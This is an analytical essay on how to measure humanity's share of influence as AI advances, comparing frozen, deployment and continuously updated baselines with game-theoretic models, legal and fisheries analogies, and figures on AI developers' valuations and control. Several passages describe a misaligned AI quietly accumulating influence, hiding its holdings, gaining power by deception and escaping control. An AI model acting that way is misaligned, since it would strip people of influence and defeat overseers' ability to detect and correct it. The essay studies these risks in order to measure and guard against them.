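If strategy-stealing works, an extra percentage point of influence is worth about 1% of the future in expectation, whenever somebody gains it. The agreement would guarantee that 1% for points gained before deployment and make points gained afterwards worthless. People who would have competed for influence over many years would therefore have a reason to do it all before deployment. Keeping the date secret would not remove this incentive, since anyone who thought it might be close would still want to hold as much influence as possible when it came.

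Such a race could waste a lot. Wei Dai has proposed a toy model of a race to colonise space that shows how. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by spending what they own. Each wins a fraction of the second galaxy equal to its fraction of their total spending. If player A spends *a* and player B spends *b*, A ends up with

(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

and B's result has the same form. In equilibrium each spends 0.25, which is half of what it has. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If both had spent only a token amount, each would have finished with almost 1. The race destroys a quarter of everything, yet both players still have exactly half of what remains. Anyone who looked only at their shares would see no loss.

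A race before deployment could work similarly, with developers using up money, political goodwill and safety margins instead of stars. They would also disagree about when the race ends. If developers gain 2 points a year while they keep a powerful system to themselves, delaying its release by six months gains them another point. A rival that is falling behind would prefer to count an earlier release as the deployment of powerful AI, and so would the public, which loses 13 points before deployment in the three-date example. Investors' expectations could also matter, since they can raise a company's valuation before it releases anything.

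### Critical dates in territorial disputes

International law has dealt with similar behaviour for a century. When two states claim the same territory, a court may choose a "critical date", after which neither state can improve its claim by putting up a flag or building a lighthouse, for example.

An early example is the Island of Palmas case, which the Swiss jurist Max Huber decided as arbitrator in 1928. The island lies between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, and the Americans claimed that the cession included the island. In 1906 an American general visited and found a Dutch flag flying there. Huber asked who had sovereignty at the time of the cession, since Spain could not cede what it did not own. He held that events between 1898 and 1906 could not settle this by themselves, although they might help show what the situation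 had been just before 1898. The American claim went back to Spain's discovery of the region. Huber thought discovery alone could not outweigh the authority that the Dutch had long exercised on the island, and he awarded it to the Netherlands.

In the Minquiers and Ecrehos case (1953), France and the United Kingdom both claimed two groups of islets and rocks between Jersey and the French coast. They also disagreed about the critical date. France proposed 1839, when they made a fishing agreement, which would have excluded more than a century of British activity on the islets. The United Kingdom proposed 1950, when they agreed to go to court. The International Court of Justice found that the dispute over sovereignty had begun in 1886 for the Ecrehos and 1888 for the Minquiers, when France first claimed them. It was still willing to consider later acts that continued what a state had already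 been doing, unless the state had acted to improve its legal position. It awarded both groups to the United Kingdom.

The exception for ordinary activity is sensible, and a rule for AI could include a similar one. A developer could keep what it earned by selling software as before, but not computing power it bought up the week before a deadline. However, AI companies buy computing power all the time, so the purpose of a purchase would often be hard to prove.

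It is also unclear when the dispute over humanity's influence began, or whether it has. France and the United Kingdom had each publicly claimed the same rocks. Between the public and AI developers, one possible start date is March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Another is the date of the first law or lawsuit that directly challenges a developer's power. A misaligned system may never announce a claim, because doing so would alert the people who could stop it. If the critical date depended on an announcement, the system could keep gaining influence for as long as it stayed quiet.

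The 2023 letter came long before Astra. If it started the dispute, the analogy supports a reference date earlier than deployment, at least between the public and developers. There could also be several reference dates, since the court in 1953 used different years for two nearby groups of rocks.

More importantly, the analogy does not justify the deployment baseline. A critical date limits which acts can support a claim, but the court still examines the history before that date to decide who has the better title. Huber went back more than two hundred years. The deployment baseline skips that inquiry and treats whatever each group holds on the day of deployment as its proper share. Under the doctrine, a misaligned system could not keep its first 2 points merely because it took them before the critical date.

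### Does the share at deployment predict the final share?

Even if the date were clear and nobody raced towards it, humans might not keep the share they held. In 2026 Wei Dai described a game in which two players start with equal chances and one of them does best to give up immediately. At most one player can win, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
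| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would rather win, but would much prefer B winning to a disaster in which both lose. B cares only about winning. A moves first, and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, except that B's button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

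We can solve the game by starting with B's decision. Pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this, and so expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing first, and 2 from surrendering, because B then wins for certain. A therefore surrenders, and B gets everything without taking any risk.

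The result depends on B being indifferent between disaster and A's victory. If B, like A, valued the other player's victory at 2, B would expect 2.5 from passing and 1.8 from pressing. Both players would then pass, and each would win half the time. A loses the original game because B can credibly threaten to risk disaster and A cannot. Taylor's theorem does not apply because it requires payoffs with a fixed total, and here they add up to 3, 5 or 0, depending on the outcome.

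The game has parallels with a contest between humans and a misaligned system that cares little whether people survive. But its outcome depends heavily on the payoffs chosen for the example. If A valued B's victory at 1 instead of 2, A would press the button rather than surrender. How closely real contests resemble the game depends on how much could be destroyed and who would mind losing it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be mostly constant-sum for those who care about the long-run future, because they mainly want long-run resources and one party's gain in resources is usually another's loss. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could destroy everything in its path. He also agreed that strategy-stealing fails if alignment remains unsolved, and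 that even if it is solved, copying a strategy could require extreme measures, such as living in a bunker to stay safe from engineered diseases.

Wei Dai was not persuaded. He thought wars could destroy resources on a large scale, and that the possibility of war gives an advantage to whoever is more willing to fight. He also thought a race to settle space could consume much of what the racers wanted, as in his model of the two galaxies. Greenblatt guessed that a tiny fraction of available resources would be enough to send probes out at nearly the highest possible speed, so using more would gain little. Wei Dai answered that a player could still use more to build extra ships. Neither was certain of the physics. They also disagreed about whether easy negotiation would solve the problem. It would probably prevent some waste, but A loses Wei Dai's game even though the players already avoid all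 waste.

Some critics consider the assumption plainly false. One commenter thought Christiano should have concluded from his list of problems that it is "more-or-less totally false". An unaligned AI could start a pandemic that hurts humans but not the AI. Humans quarrel with each other and obey laws that such an AI would ignore, and making their own AI systems safe may make those systems less capable. A more sympathetic reader replied to Wei Dai that people who invoke strategy-stealing don't usually take it for granted. They use it to ask why humans would lose in a particular situation, and by how much.

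That seems the most defensible use of the idea, and it limits what a share measured at deployment can tell us. Greenblatt's defence starts from the point when people have solved alignment, which could be long after developers deploy powerful AI, and the deployment share could be badly out of date by then. If his critics are right, no starting share reliably predicts later influence. The deployment baseline is even weaker as a rule for who may keep what, because it rewards anyone who takes influence early and lets developers affect when everyone's share is measured.

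Measuring shares around deployment would still be worthwhile, because it could help test the assumption. If misaligned systems hold 2% on that day and strategy-stealing works from then on, their expected share ten years later is at most 2%. Their chance of reaching 10% or more is then at most one in five, because a higher chance would by itself push the expected share above 2%. A rise to 10%, as in the three-date example, would therefore be some evidence against the assumption, and a rise to 40%, which has at most a one in twenty chance, would be much stronger evidence. The test is sensitive to small mistakes in the baseline. If the systems had really held 4% at deployment and had hidden half of it, the chance of reaching 10% could be as high as two in five.

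## What follows if the baseline is updated continuously?

Updating removes the need to choose a single date. Someone measures humanity's share at regular intervals and judges each new figure against the one before it. With yearly updates, the loss in year *t* is

*h*(*t* − 1) − *h*(*t*)

where *h*(*t*) is the share humans hold at the end of that year. A baseline that really changed at every instant would always equal the current share and never show a loss, so any usable version needs an interval.

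In the three-date example, humanity's share falls from 98% to 90% in the ten years after deployment. If it falls steadily, each yearly report shows a loss of 0.8 points. If people agreed to act only when humanity lost more than one point in a year, they would never act, even though humanity would lose 8 points over the decade. At exactly one point a year, humanity's share could fall from 98% to nothing in 98 years without triggering the rule. During the original ten years, the public loses 1.4 points a year, so the rule would have worked if people had applied it to the public alone.

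After each update, nobody is held accountable for earlier losses, though anyone with the old reports can still add up ten losses of 0.8 points to get a total of 8. If people used the updated baseline as a target, misaligned systems would have to give back at most last year's 0.8 points.

A rule could instead limit the loss to a percentage of whatever humans still hold. Under a limit of 2% a year, their share could halve in about 35 years, because 0.98³⁵ is roughly 0.49. Starting from 98%, humans could hold less than half of all influence after 34 years, and Taylor's theorem would then guarantee them nothing. The one-point rule would be a poor check on this decline. The losses would breach it at first, when they were nearly two points a year, but not once the human share dropped below half, since 2% of 50% is one point.

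Short intervals also make slow losses hard to distinguish from measurement errors. Suppose each yearly estimate of humanity's share is typically off by 2 points, independently of the others, which would be remarkably accurate. The difference between two estimates is typically off by about 2.8 points, more than three times the real yearly loss. The difference between an estimate made at deployment and one made ten years later has the same typical error, but the real loss by then is 8 points.

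### Gradual disempowerment

Humans might lose most of their influence in small steps like these. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary improvements in AI could permanently disempower humanity even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well now. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which gives whoever is in charge a reason to look after them. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

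AI would weaken the dependence by taking over people's roles. For more than a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, most people lose their main income, and with it their say over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their money. A government with automated forces would also no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

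Companies and states that keep people in charge would fall behind those that don't, so each has a reason to hand over a little more control. Losing influence in one area also leads to losses in others. Companies can use their growing wealth to lobby and advertise for further automation. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it at a time when it is ceasing to need them.

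Economic growth can hide a falling share of influence. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people get richer while their share of influence falls, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet even basic needs. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who compared each year's wages with the previous year's would see gains until wages peaked.

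The paper proposes tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But it acknowledges that we often lack an external reference point for how well a society serves people. An updated baseline avoids this difficulty by comparing society with itself a year earlier, but for the same reason it can miss a slow decline.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If mass unemployment caused a political backlash that slowed AI progress, the yearly losses might shrink by themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Early losses would then mostly be transfers between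 humans, and humanity's total share would hardly change. Ryan Greenblatt has objected that aligned AI representatives could keep people's shares roughly constant.

The problem may be worst in armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline so subtly that no one notices until people have ceded their authority. It suggests long-running studies as one way to detect the decline. Such studies would need to keep their early measurements rather than replace them.

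### Would owning capital protect people?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) expects that if nobody needed human labour, people would not keep their influence by owning the land, companies and computers that AI depends on. Millidge compares humanity with the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the industrial revolution. Within one or two centuries the aristocracy had lost its dominance, in many countries without violence.

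One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and much of the growth went to newcomers who started small and reinvested their profits. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything new, just as investors today cannot buy into every start-up. They also could not charge industrialists the full value of a site, because they didn't know how much a factory on it would earn. Shareholders usually have much less control over a company than its managers do, and they would have even less if the managers were AI systems.

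Small losses of this kind compound. If 1% of what humans hold passes to AI systems in each round of growth, humans have about 90% left after ten rounds and about half after 69. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. If a round takes a year, these losses never breach the one-point rule, because 1% of any share is at most one percentage point.

Readers disputed the history in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One said that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, and others answered that this leaves out all the noble families who lost everything. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that large fortunes earn higher returns, which favours old fortunes. The biggest American university endowments did so from 1980 to 2010, apparently because they can hire better managers and reach more investments.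 This might help humans keep their total share, but it would concentrate that share among fewer of them, so the public could lose a great deal even if the total did not fall.

Another reader made essentially the strategy-stealing argument. If people can align AI without making it less competitive, owners with a given percentage of the capital also have that percentage of the managers and workers, all completely loyal to them. The owners would no longer know less than their rivals and would probably keep most of their capital.

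Even with loyal AI, shares could shift because of what people want. In his talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith distinguishes the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue a goal from the disadvantages of the goal itself. A paperclip maximiser gathers resources to make something, so people can copy everything it does until it starts making paperclips. But Carlsmith also imagines "locusts", which want only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. People who wanted to use the galaxy would not copy that, and they could not negotiate a slower pace, because locusts value the race for its own sake. His more familiar examples of disadvantages are refusing to lie or steal, having to protect fragile human bodies, and spending time on reflection.

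A small advantage of this kind would barely show up in yearly reports. Suppose a system holds 2% of all influence and its resources grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's. It will hold half of influence after about 390 years, without ever gaining more than a quarter of a percentage point in a single year.

How much this matters depends on poorly understood physics. A commenter on the talk thought that defenders would probably have the advantage in space, and guessed that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require people to restrict such competition, but he is frightened by how much control this might take.

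### Shifting baselines in fisheries

People can also update a baseline without meaning to. In "Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries" (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of their careers as normal. By the time the next generation begins, there are fewer fish, and that lower number becomes the new normal. As a result, scientists underestimate the losses from overfishing and set recovery targets too low.

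Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. For example, a colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, complained about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets. By the time Pauly wrote, bluefin had largely disappeared from those waters.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found the same pattern among fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. In a study published in 2005, they interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones, and on their best days they had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common there.

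With AI, the shift might take years rather than generations. Someone who starts work in 2030 may find it normal for AI systems to approve loans and draft laws. The fisheries analogy is weaker for how influence is divided among humans, which has no natural level comparable to the size of an unfished stock. It works better for humanity's total share, which was 100% before AI systems held any influence.

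### The case for updating

Updating avoids the frozen baseline's trouble with fairly earned influence, because the results of elections, sales and inheritances become part of the baseline at the next reset. People born after the first measurement are counted at the next one, so they don't need a share taken from somebody else's. Updating also removes the need to work out who held how much influence in 2015.

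Updating also limits disruption, because people who have built careers around the current distribution of influence never face a demand to reverse thirty years of change. A yearly check also encourages people to respond to a new loss quickly, before the other side has made itself hard to remove.

Some people would extend this tolerance to AI. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* describes a peaceful transition to a world where humans and AI systems share power and both benefit. One LessWrong commenter thought that AI systems might deserve control over the future just as human children do, and that humans who clung to their share would be like aristocrats who tried to stop the industrial revolution. Another commenter responded by asking whether the same reasoning would entitle him to all of the first commenter's possessions.

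A continuously updated baseline includes stolen influence as well as earned influence, so the case for updating is only as strong as the reasons to think that most changes in influence are fair. Those reasons may be decent for a prosperous democracy in an ordinary decade, but they are much weaker when AI systems could be acquiring influence by deception.

### Agreements that shift influence

Shares could also change under a rule that everyone agreed to in advance. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an AI system that acts on behalf of several people, or "principals". They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where no change would make one principal better off without making another worse off, each by their own estimate. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the principals share beliefs, such a policy gives each one's interests a fixed weight.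 Critch and Russell prove that if the principals' beliefs differ, the weights have to shift towards whoever predicted events better.

A principal's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened, with all the weights then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and one gave an 80% chance to an event that then happens, while the other gave it 20%. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so after scaling the weights are 80% and 20%.

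A cake example shows why people would agree to this. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If they split it, each gets 20. If whoever is right about the colour gets the whole cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

A party's influence can therefore fall without anyone having wronged it, but this only weakly supports an updated baseline. The weights in the theorem depend on predictions, not on what each party has acquired since the last reset. The principals must also choose their starting weights, so even their agreement has a reference date.

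Such an agreement could be bad for the public. In the 80/20 example, each party expects to end up with 68% of the weight on average, and they can't both be right. Three such events in a row would leave the better predictor with more than 98%. AI developers probably forecast AI progress better than most people do, so such a deal could move a lot of influence to them. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the public learned from developers' forecasts before signing, it would have less to lose. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the losers are willing to honour it. The theorem would not apply to a misaligned system that never made an agreement with anyone.

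### Baselines for an agent's side effects

AI researchers face a similar choice when they train an agent to do a job without breaking things. One method subtracts from the agent's reward a penalty that grows as the world departs from some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

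| Baseline | State of the world that it uses | Fault it can produce | Closest option for humanity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent blocks changes that others make | Frozen baseline |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work | None of the three |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent gets away with delayed harm | Updated baseline |

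In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three penalties the researchers tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt because the meal would be irreversible. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. With the inaction baseline, some versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a side effect.

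The stepwise baseline avoided both faults, but it misses some delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues corrected for this by also simulating what would happen afterwards if the agent took no further action. They did not solve a related problem. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent that drove safely but spilled the passenger's coffee would receive no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

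Baselines for influence can fail in similar ways. Someone who used a frozen baseline as a target might reverse the result of a fair election, just as the agent removed the sushi. A contract that transfers influence in five years has no effect on this year's figure. A race between AI developers resembles the winding road. Each company can truthfully claim that a rival would have automated a job if it hadn't, so its own decision didn't reduce the public's influence, even while the public's share keeps falling.

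The match is imperfect. An updated baseline uses last year's actual share, whereas stepwise inaction uses an estimate of what would have happened without the latest action. The yearly figures would therefore include the effect of the five-year contract only after it was too late to refuse to sign. The inaction baseline corresponds to the share humans would hold if nobody had built AI, rather than a share they held on any date. Researchers can also build a penalty into an agent's reward, but not into a whole economy or a misaligned system that has already escaped control.

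Researchers still disagree about which baseline is best. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reports an argument that agents often should undo their effects, and adds that doing nothing is not always safe. *Low impact agency* (2023) raises the concern that an agent might do harm while undoing its earlier actions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because it penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction. Whether undoing is desirable also matters for influence, because if an AI system accidentally gained influence, people would want it to give it back, but an updated baseline would provide no reason to do so after the next reset.

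### Emission permits and the reward for recent gains

If each group had a right to keep whatever it held at the last reset, every reset would be a new reference date, and the race described for the day of deployment would never end. Economists have studied a milder version of this incentive in programs that give companies free permits to emit greenhouse gases. A government can fix each company's allocation in advance or update it based on the company's recent record.

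Suppose a permit is worth €50, and each tonne of steel that a company makes this year earns it half a permit next year. Each tonne then brings in about €25 on top of the price of steel, so the company can profit from making steel even if it sells each tonne at a loss of almost €25. The update acts as a subsidy for output. If total emissions are fixed, the emissions from the extra steel have to be offset by cuts elsewhere, which cost more than making less steel would.

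Christoph Böhringer and Andreas Lange found an exception among rules of this kind in "On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances" (2005). Companies can still cut emissions where it is cheapest when permits are updated by recent emissions, although this rule rewards pollution directly and so seems worse than updating by output. This happens if the total number of permits is fixed, nobody can bring in permits from outside, and every company earns the same reward per tonne emitted. The permit price then rises until it cancels the reward.

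Shares of influence have a fixed total, as permits do, but a constant race for them seems unlikely to cancel out in the same way. A higher permit price only moves money from buyers to sellers, whereas rivals who compete for influence can destroy the resources they spend, as in Wei Dai's model of the two galaxies. Even if the race wasted nothing, the public would lose influence if developers won it.

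### Can an updated baseline be repaired?

Comparing the current share with an average of past years makes slow losses easier to see. In the tenth year after deployment, the average of the previous ten yearly figures is 94.4%, so humanity is 4.4 points short instead of 0.8. An error in any one past figure also matters less. But if the decline continues at the same speed, the gap stays at 4.4 points. With a ten-year average, the one-point rule would still permit a steady loss of about 0.18 points a year, or 18 points a century.

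Another option is to lower the baseline only for transfers that people consented to. Suppose that of the 8 points misaligned systems gained after deployment, people freely gave up 5 and lost 3 to theft. The baseline would fall from 98% to 93%, leaving humanity 3 points short. Unlike ordinary updating, this rule distinguishes trade from theft. But someone has to trace every transfer back to a starting share, so the rule still needs old records and a reference date.

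It also needs a test for genuine consent. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference to AI as disempowering only when it distorts people's picture of reality, their values or their actions. A transfer that people agreed to under such distortions presumably shouldn't lower the baseline. Transfers can also take influence from third parties. If a company willingly lets an AI system make its decisions, and competition then forces its rivals to do the same, the rivals' employees have lost influence without agreeing to anything.

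A simpler option is to let the baseline move with events but set a fixed floor, and to treat any fall below it as a breach, however slowly it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. People can delegate work to AI and stay in control as long as they can still change the rules and take their authority back. The floor could therefore be the smallest share from which humans could recover, plus a margin for delay. If humans were losing 2 percentage points a year and needed five years to notice and respond, the margin would have to be at least 10 points.

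A floor of this kind depends on what humans can still do, so nobody has to defend a reference date. It is hard to say how high the floor should be. Taylor's theorem suggests that it should be no lower than half, but Kulveit and colleagues say that research is still needed to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Beren Millidge warns that humans could pass the point of no return while they still owned most of the capital, because AI systems would already be running the companies. Humans might therefore reach a floor measured by ownership only after it was too late.

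A floor would leave losses above it unchecked. With a floor at 85%, humanity in the three-date example could lose 0.8 percentage points a year for 16 years before anyone had to act. Yearly updates with a floor would be a useful alarm, but people would still need the old figures to know how much influence humanity had lost.

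## How does each choice treat influence that has passed to AI developers?

AI developers are human, so influence that passes to them stays within humanity's total. In the three-date example, developers' share of all influence rises from 3% to 20%, but humanity's total falls only because misaligned systems gain 10 points. If those systems had gained nothing, humanity would have held 100% on every date, even if developers had ended up with 97% and the public with 3%. Someone who cares only about the total can therefore ignore developers' gains when choosing a reference date.

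The baseline date matters if "humanity" means people in general. The public has lost 27 points of influence since before transformative AI, 17 of them to developers. It has lost 14 points since deployment, 6 of them to developers. Under annual updating, it loses 1.4 points each year, including 0.6 to developers. Developers are therefore the main recipients of the public's lost influence under the earliest baseline, but misaligned systems are the main recipients under the two later ones.

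The strategy-stealing argument also applies to contests among humans. Taylor's Theorem 2 covers any large coalition, so we can treat the public as the majority and everyone else as its opponents. If the public held 84% of influence at deployment, it could match its opponents' 16% five times over, and the theorem would guarantee it five sixths of the future in expectation, or about 83%. This guarantee requires that the public can do whatever developers can do with the same amount of influence. If the public's share fell to 70%, that would be only weak evidence that this condition had failed, because the probability of so large a fall by chance could be as high as 56%.

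### How much have developers gained?

Wealth is a rough guide to influence, but it is easier to measure than most of the alternatives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth $965 billion in May 2026 (iefimerida, *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*). It went public that November at a price that implied a value of about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, which took the higher figure to about $1.75 trillion (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

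OpenAI is still private. It raised about $11 billion in early November at a $1.25 trillion valuation, up from $852 billion in March, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. It had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but investors had become more nervous about AI.

Revenue has grown even faster than these valuations. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Much of this money goes to other companies. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed nearly $900 billion to future computing. Microsoft received $10 billion from its deals with OpenAI in the same quarter, for cloud computing and as a share of OpenAI's revenue (Ámbito, *Microsoft generó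 u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*).

Together the two developers are worth about $3 trillion. If the baseline is early 2015, when neither company existed, all of that is a gain. If the baseline is the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the gain is about $1.2 trillion, based on the last valuations before the release. More than $100 billion of that gain is cash from new investors. A baseline reset every few hours would mostly track investor sentiment. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's valuation fell by about $250 billion from about $2 trillion at the open, though nobody's control over AI had changed.

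Household wealth worldwide is about $500 trillion, so $3 trillion is about 0.6% of it. That is far below the 14% and 20% that developers hold in the invented example. The example may exaggerate developers' influence, but ownership could also be a poor measure of it.

### Who owns the companies, and who controls them?

Most of the $3 trillion belongs to people and institutions that don't run either company. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns about 13% of OpenAI (TNOnline's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI*). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit from which the company grew, received 26% in an October 2025 restructuring. Slashdot, quoting The New York Times, puts the foundation's fortune at $167 billion (*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). A 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion at the November valuation, so the $167 billion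 figure presumably reflects an older valuation or a reduced stake.

Amazon and Google each own more than 5% of Anthropic. The company's seven founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the first day's closing price, their shares were worth about $163 billion in total, roughly 9% of the company.

But the founders control far more than 9% of the votes. Founder LLC, a company they own together, holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and their ordinary shares bring the total to about 61%. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the board. If "developers" means the people who control the company, the founders' 9% stake understates their influence. Counting every shareholder as a developer would include many members of the public who have almost no say.

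Founder LLC's votes also work like a frozen baseline. They don't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own, and new shares cannot dilute them (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). The founders could sell most of their stock and keep a majority of the votes. But the arrangement is not permanent. The board will be organised differently once most of the founders have left and the special share is gone (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

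A valuation also leaves out what control is used for, because a share price mainly measures expected profits. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that a small group will make judgments about safety, access and acceptable uses that may shape Claude for years. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The public may well benefit from that decision, but the public doesn't make it, even though it matters greatly to them.

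Valuations can overstate influence too. Khaleej Times cites a Capgemini study in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which customers can run themselves. If customers can easily leave a developer, it has less power over them than one would infer from its revenue.

### How did the influence change hands?

Some of developers' influence comes from ordinary sales. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Presumably most of them thought Claude was worth the price.

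People can also give up influence without realizing it. Suppose a company buys an AI system to handle its accounts, and five years later nobody on its staff can do the work. The company never really agreed to depend on the seller when it bought the software. Losses like this add up in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and people may notice them only long after the sale.

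Other transfers happened without consent, according to those who lost out. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used its articles to train AI models without permission. If the newspaper is right, part of OpenAI's value comes from articles the company should have paid for.

Governments also grant influence, through contracts, permits and legal privileges. OpenAI restructured after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have sued to stop the restructuring. A military contract can give a developer influence over how armed forces use AI, though the developer and the military may disagree about how much. Moran notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military use in 2026.

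| How influence passed to developers | Example | When it mostly happens | Baselines that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for value | A subscription to Claude | Before and after deployment | Deployment, for earlier sales; updated, after the next reset |
| Given up without understanding | Dependence on one supplier | Mostly after deployment | Updated, after the next reset |
| Taken without consent | Disputed use of articles for training | Largely before deployment | Deployment; updated |
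| Granted by governments | Approval of a restructuring | Before and after deployment | Deployment, for earlier grants; updated, after the next reset |

None of the baselines takes into account how a transfer happened, which makes the deployment baseline hard to defend for measuring shifts in influence between developers and the public. A company has to train a model before deploying it, so under this baseline any influence it gained by taking training material without consent is part of its starting share, while a voluntary sale after deployment counts as the public's loss. The pre-AI baseline at least counts both as losses, and someone could then decide which ones call for a remedy. Under South Africa's restitution law, claims similarly depend on how claimants lost their land as well as when.

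### Greenblatt and Duvenaud on shifts among humans

Greenblatt objected to *Gradual Disempowerment* in a discussion with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. Greenblatt reasoned that people own capital and have other influence, and that AI could represent each of them very well and very cheaply. If these representatives were aligned, something like the strategy-stealing assumption could hold. People would then expect to keep the fraction of influence they started with, at least if they saved rather than consumed. He thought this could work tolerably well without any coordination.

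Greenblatt expected some influence to move between humans, for example if states became more powerful. He called these one-time shifts. Competition over bribes, for instance, would change who held power without reducing the total, and people could account for that in advance. He assumes that everyone has a superintelligent, aligned representative and that humans have become hard to kill with engineered diseases.

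Duvenaud accepted that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough, but he worried about races to the bottom. Even people with loyal AI advisers might see a bad outcome coming and fail to avoid it because they found it too hard to coordinate. He also thought that the more slowly things change, the harder it becomes to tell a selfish power grab from an effort to grow fast enough to survive. He asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab.

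He imagined a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI internally. Factions fight over its instructions, and the AI ends up helping one power structure grow while everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt agreed that aligning an AI to a target seriously at odds with humanity as a whole could cause an existential problem. He also accepted that power among humans might become extremely unequal. But he had read the paper as making a stronger claim, that humans would lose control altogether.

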